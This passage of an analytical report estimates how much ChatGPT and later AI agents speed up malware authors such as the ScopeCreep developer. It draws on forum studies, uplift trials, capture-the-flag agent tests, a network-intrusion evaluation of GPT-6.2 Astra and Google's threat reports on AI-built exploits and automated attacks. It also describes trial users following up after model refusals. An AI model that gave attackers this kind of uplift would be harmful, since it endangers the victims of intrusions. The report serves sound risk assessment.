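The time ChatGPT saved depends on how much of the project it could help with and how much faster it made that part. Suppose ScopeCreep would have taken 20 days without ChatGPT, and ChatGPT could help with half of the work. If that half went twice as fast, it would take five days instead of 10. The whole project would then take 15 days, so the author would finish it 1.33 times as fast. Even if ChatGPT did its half instantly, the other half would still take 10 days, and the project would go only twice as fast.

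These numbers are invented, but the same formula works for any others. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much one faster component speeds up a whole computer.

| Share of the work that the model helps with | Overall speed if that share goes twice as fast | Overall speed if that share takes no time |
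|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 times | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 1.33 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.82 times | 10 times |

OpenAI gives no figure for how much of the work ChatGPT helped with or how much time it saved. The share may have been small, since no known request concerns the packer or the password theft, and the author also had to build the fake project page and attract downloads. Checking ChatGPT's answers and explaining the problem again from each new account also took time. But debugging can take up much of a programming project, and one difficult bug can delay everything else.

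### What people say on criminal forums

The broadest evidence about ordinary cybercriminals comes from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched the collection for words related to AI and found 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. They used software to sort these discussions by topic and read 3,203 of them closely.

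They found that chatbots mostly replaced things programmers already did, such as pasting in other people's code and looking up error messages. Most of those who benefited could already program. One forum user warned that a beginner wouldn't know which part of the code had broken and would struggle even to ask ChatGPT for a fix. Beginners got more from ready-made scripts, which are plentiful on the forums.

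The researchers saw no credible account of a model finding a new security flaw or making a remote-access trojan harder to detect. When one user posted a guide to disguising known malware using DeepSeek, another replied that a threat analyst would be delighted if this was how people were building the next generation of malware.

ScopeCreep fits this picture fairly well. Its author could already program, and a faulty web request is the sort of problem people used to look up with a search engine. But the malicious Python library and the antivirus exclusions went beyond generic programming.

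The study also gives a reason to expect a small effect on cybercrime as a whole. Hughes and colleagues argue that coding was not what held most of it back. Criminals buy or copy many of their tools and spend much of their effort on administration, finding customers and turning the proceeds into cash. In the calculation above, this means the share of the work that a coding assistant can help with is low. That share was probably higher for ScopeCreep's author, who was writing their own program.

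Time savings are also easy to overestimate. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025, around when ScopeCreep was being written, in which software developers expected AI tools to make them faster but took 19% longer to finish their tasks. The actor kept returning to ChatGPT and so presumably found it useful, but that doesn't show it saved time, because the developers in the experiment also found their tools useful.

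The researchers later extended the study to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 discussions. From January 2026, "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it) spread widely on the forums, mostly with Anthropic's Claude. Skilled people still got the best results, and complaints about code that its owners couldn't maintain became more common.

The study's main weakness is that it covers only forums anyone can join. It misses people who work alone or in closed groups, and ScopeCreep's author, who tried to stay hidden, may well be one of them. Hughes and colleagues answer that real gains would have produced a visible trade in new tools and guides, as earlier innovations did. That argument is good for mass-market cybercrime but weaker for a lone author with nothing to sell.

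### Two trials with volunteers

Unlike forum posts, a randomized trial can show what the same people would have managed without AI. The research organization RAND ran one on behalf of the UK AI Security Institute for *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted hacking challenges, half with AI models and half without. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out after the ScopeCreep report.

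Three of the challenges were complete attacks, each a chain of steps. Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people finished them, so chance could explain the gaps between the groups. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background.

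The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. The researchers think AI gave them some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. They are also hard to interpret, because AI may have changed who finished as well as how quickly. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI met at least one, and 40% of those had to follow up three times or more.

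AI may still have helped them. The researchers divided 157 people by skill and by access to AI, which left each group so small that only a large difference would have been noticeable.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, used a finer measure, the number of steps of a task each person completed. "Script kiddie" is slang for an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's tools. In 101 attempts at eight tasks, 38 novices worked either with code written by models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 1.71, so the true gain could be close to zero or nearly two steps.

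The novices with AI code did better in seven of the eight tasks, but the overall difference was not statistically significant when the researchers combined the effects from all eight. The combined estimate was that a novice with AI code had about a 59% chance of outdoing one without it (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no difference. The researchers suspect that eight tasks were too few to settle the question.

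Weaker participants seemed to gain the most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without help, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Part of that gain could be chance, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time anyway.

Beginners seemed to gain most in both trials, whereas the forum study found that AI mainly helps skilled people. The setting may explain the difference. In a trial, beginners get a defined task that experts know to be possible, and they get credit for partial progress. On a forum, they have to choose a project, keep it working and make money from it, and they can often download a finished tool instead. ScopeCreep's author was more like RAND's technical participants, whose measured gains were small.

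### What agents changed in 2026

The volunteers in RAND's trial used AI as a chatbot and had to carry out the attacks themselves. An AI agent is a model that can also run commands, look at the results and try again. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on RAND's challenges, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The human participants had eight hours, and almost none of them finished the harder challenges.

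The researchers' instructions gave the agent no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck. One model accidentally got some help from progress a different model had already made on the same target. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than either trial provided that AI lets unskilled people carry out attacks. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that novices with a 2025 chatbot could not.

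An agent also takes over more of the work, which matters most in the hypothetical calculation. If its share of a project rises from half to nine tenths, the greatest possible gain rises from twice as fast to ten times as fast. But ScopeCreep's author was using the ChatGPT of early 2025 and, in one exchange OpenAI describes, gave it a piece of code and asked for help debugging it, so the 2026 results are weak evidence of how much that helped.

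Hacking challenges also differ from malware development. RAND used "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system with known weaknesses and retrieves a hidden piece of text as proof. Nobody defends the system, and the player needs to succeed only once. ScopeCreep's author needed software that would keep working on many strangers' computers without antivirus programs detecting it. Both tasks involve writing and debugging code, but success in the exercises doesn't measure success at developing malware.

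The UK AI Security Institute has since set a harder test, described in its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December. Its staff built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and deliberately planned no route into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

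The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show what a criminal could do with the public version against a defended company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by saying that organizations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

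### What Google has seen attackers do

Google's threat researchers regularly report on how criminals and government hackers use AI, and their findings changed a good deal between late 2025 and late 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for November 2025 announced a "new operational phase" in which attackers were using malware that could alter its behaviour while running. The February 2026 edition was more restrained, reporting that attackers were developing malware more productively but that Google had not yet seen government-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities".

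HONESTCUE, a program in the February edition, partly resembles ScopeCreep. Its samples differed by small changes, and a single VirusTotal user had submitted them, which suggested to Google that one person or a small group of modest skill was testing it. HONESTCUE requests code from Google's Gemini model while running on the victim's computer, then uses that code to fetch more malware, but nothing suggests that ScopeCreep contacted a model after installation.

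The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for May 2026 describes a case in which AI came closer to giving attackers a new capability. Google found criminals with an exploit for a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It was the first zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped to develop. The exploit bypassed the second login code in a popular administration tool, but an attacker still needed a valid password. Google warned the maker and may have prevented a planned mass attack.

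Google based this conclusion on the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. It had "high confidence" that the criminals had used a model, but didn't think it was Gemini, so it had no conversation to check. OpenAI had the ScopeCreep conversations, which are much better evidence that the malware's author used a model, but they don't show how long the work would have taken without it.

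The May edition also says that attackers most often use models for research and troubleshooting, as other people do. Most of ScopeCreep's known requests were of this kind, so the case was typical of how attackers were still using models a year later.

Google's later reports describe operations in which AI did much more of the work. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* covers the September 2026 edition, which describes a criminal who took over an organization's cloud systems and set AI agents to work there. In less than six hours, the criminal and the agents planned, built and carried out a campaign that collected thousands of login credentials, an aim much like ScopeCreep's. Nobody knows how long the criminal would have needed without AI, but six hours allows little time for slow manual work.

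The newest edition came out on 16 November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that examines updates to widely used software, identifies the flaws they fix, then writes and runs exploits. Google believes the system carried out the first attack run entirely by AI. Google identified the hackers' language from comments in the code and did not name a group or state. The attack has no known connection with ScopeCreep.

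Google has an interest in these stories because it sells both AI and security services. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have reason to present small experiments as a major trend. According to Otto, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, but the count doesn't show how many involved AI. More code also doesn't always mean more working attacks. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most were probably AI-generated, and most didn't work.
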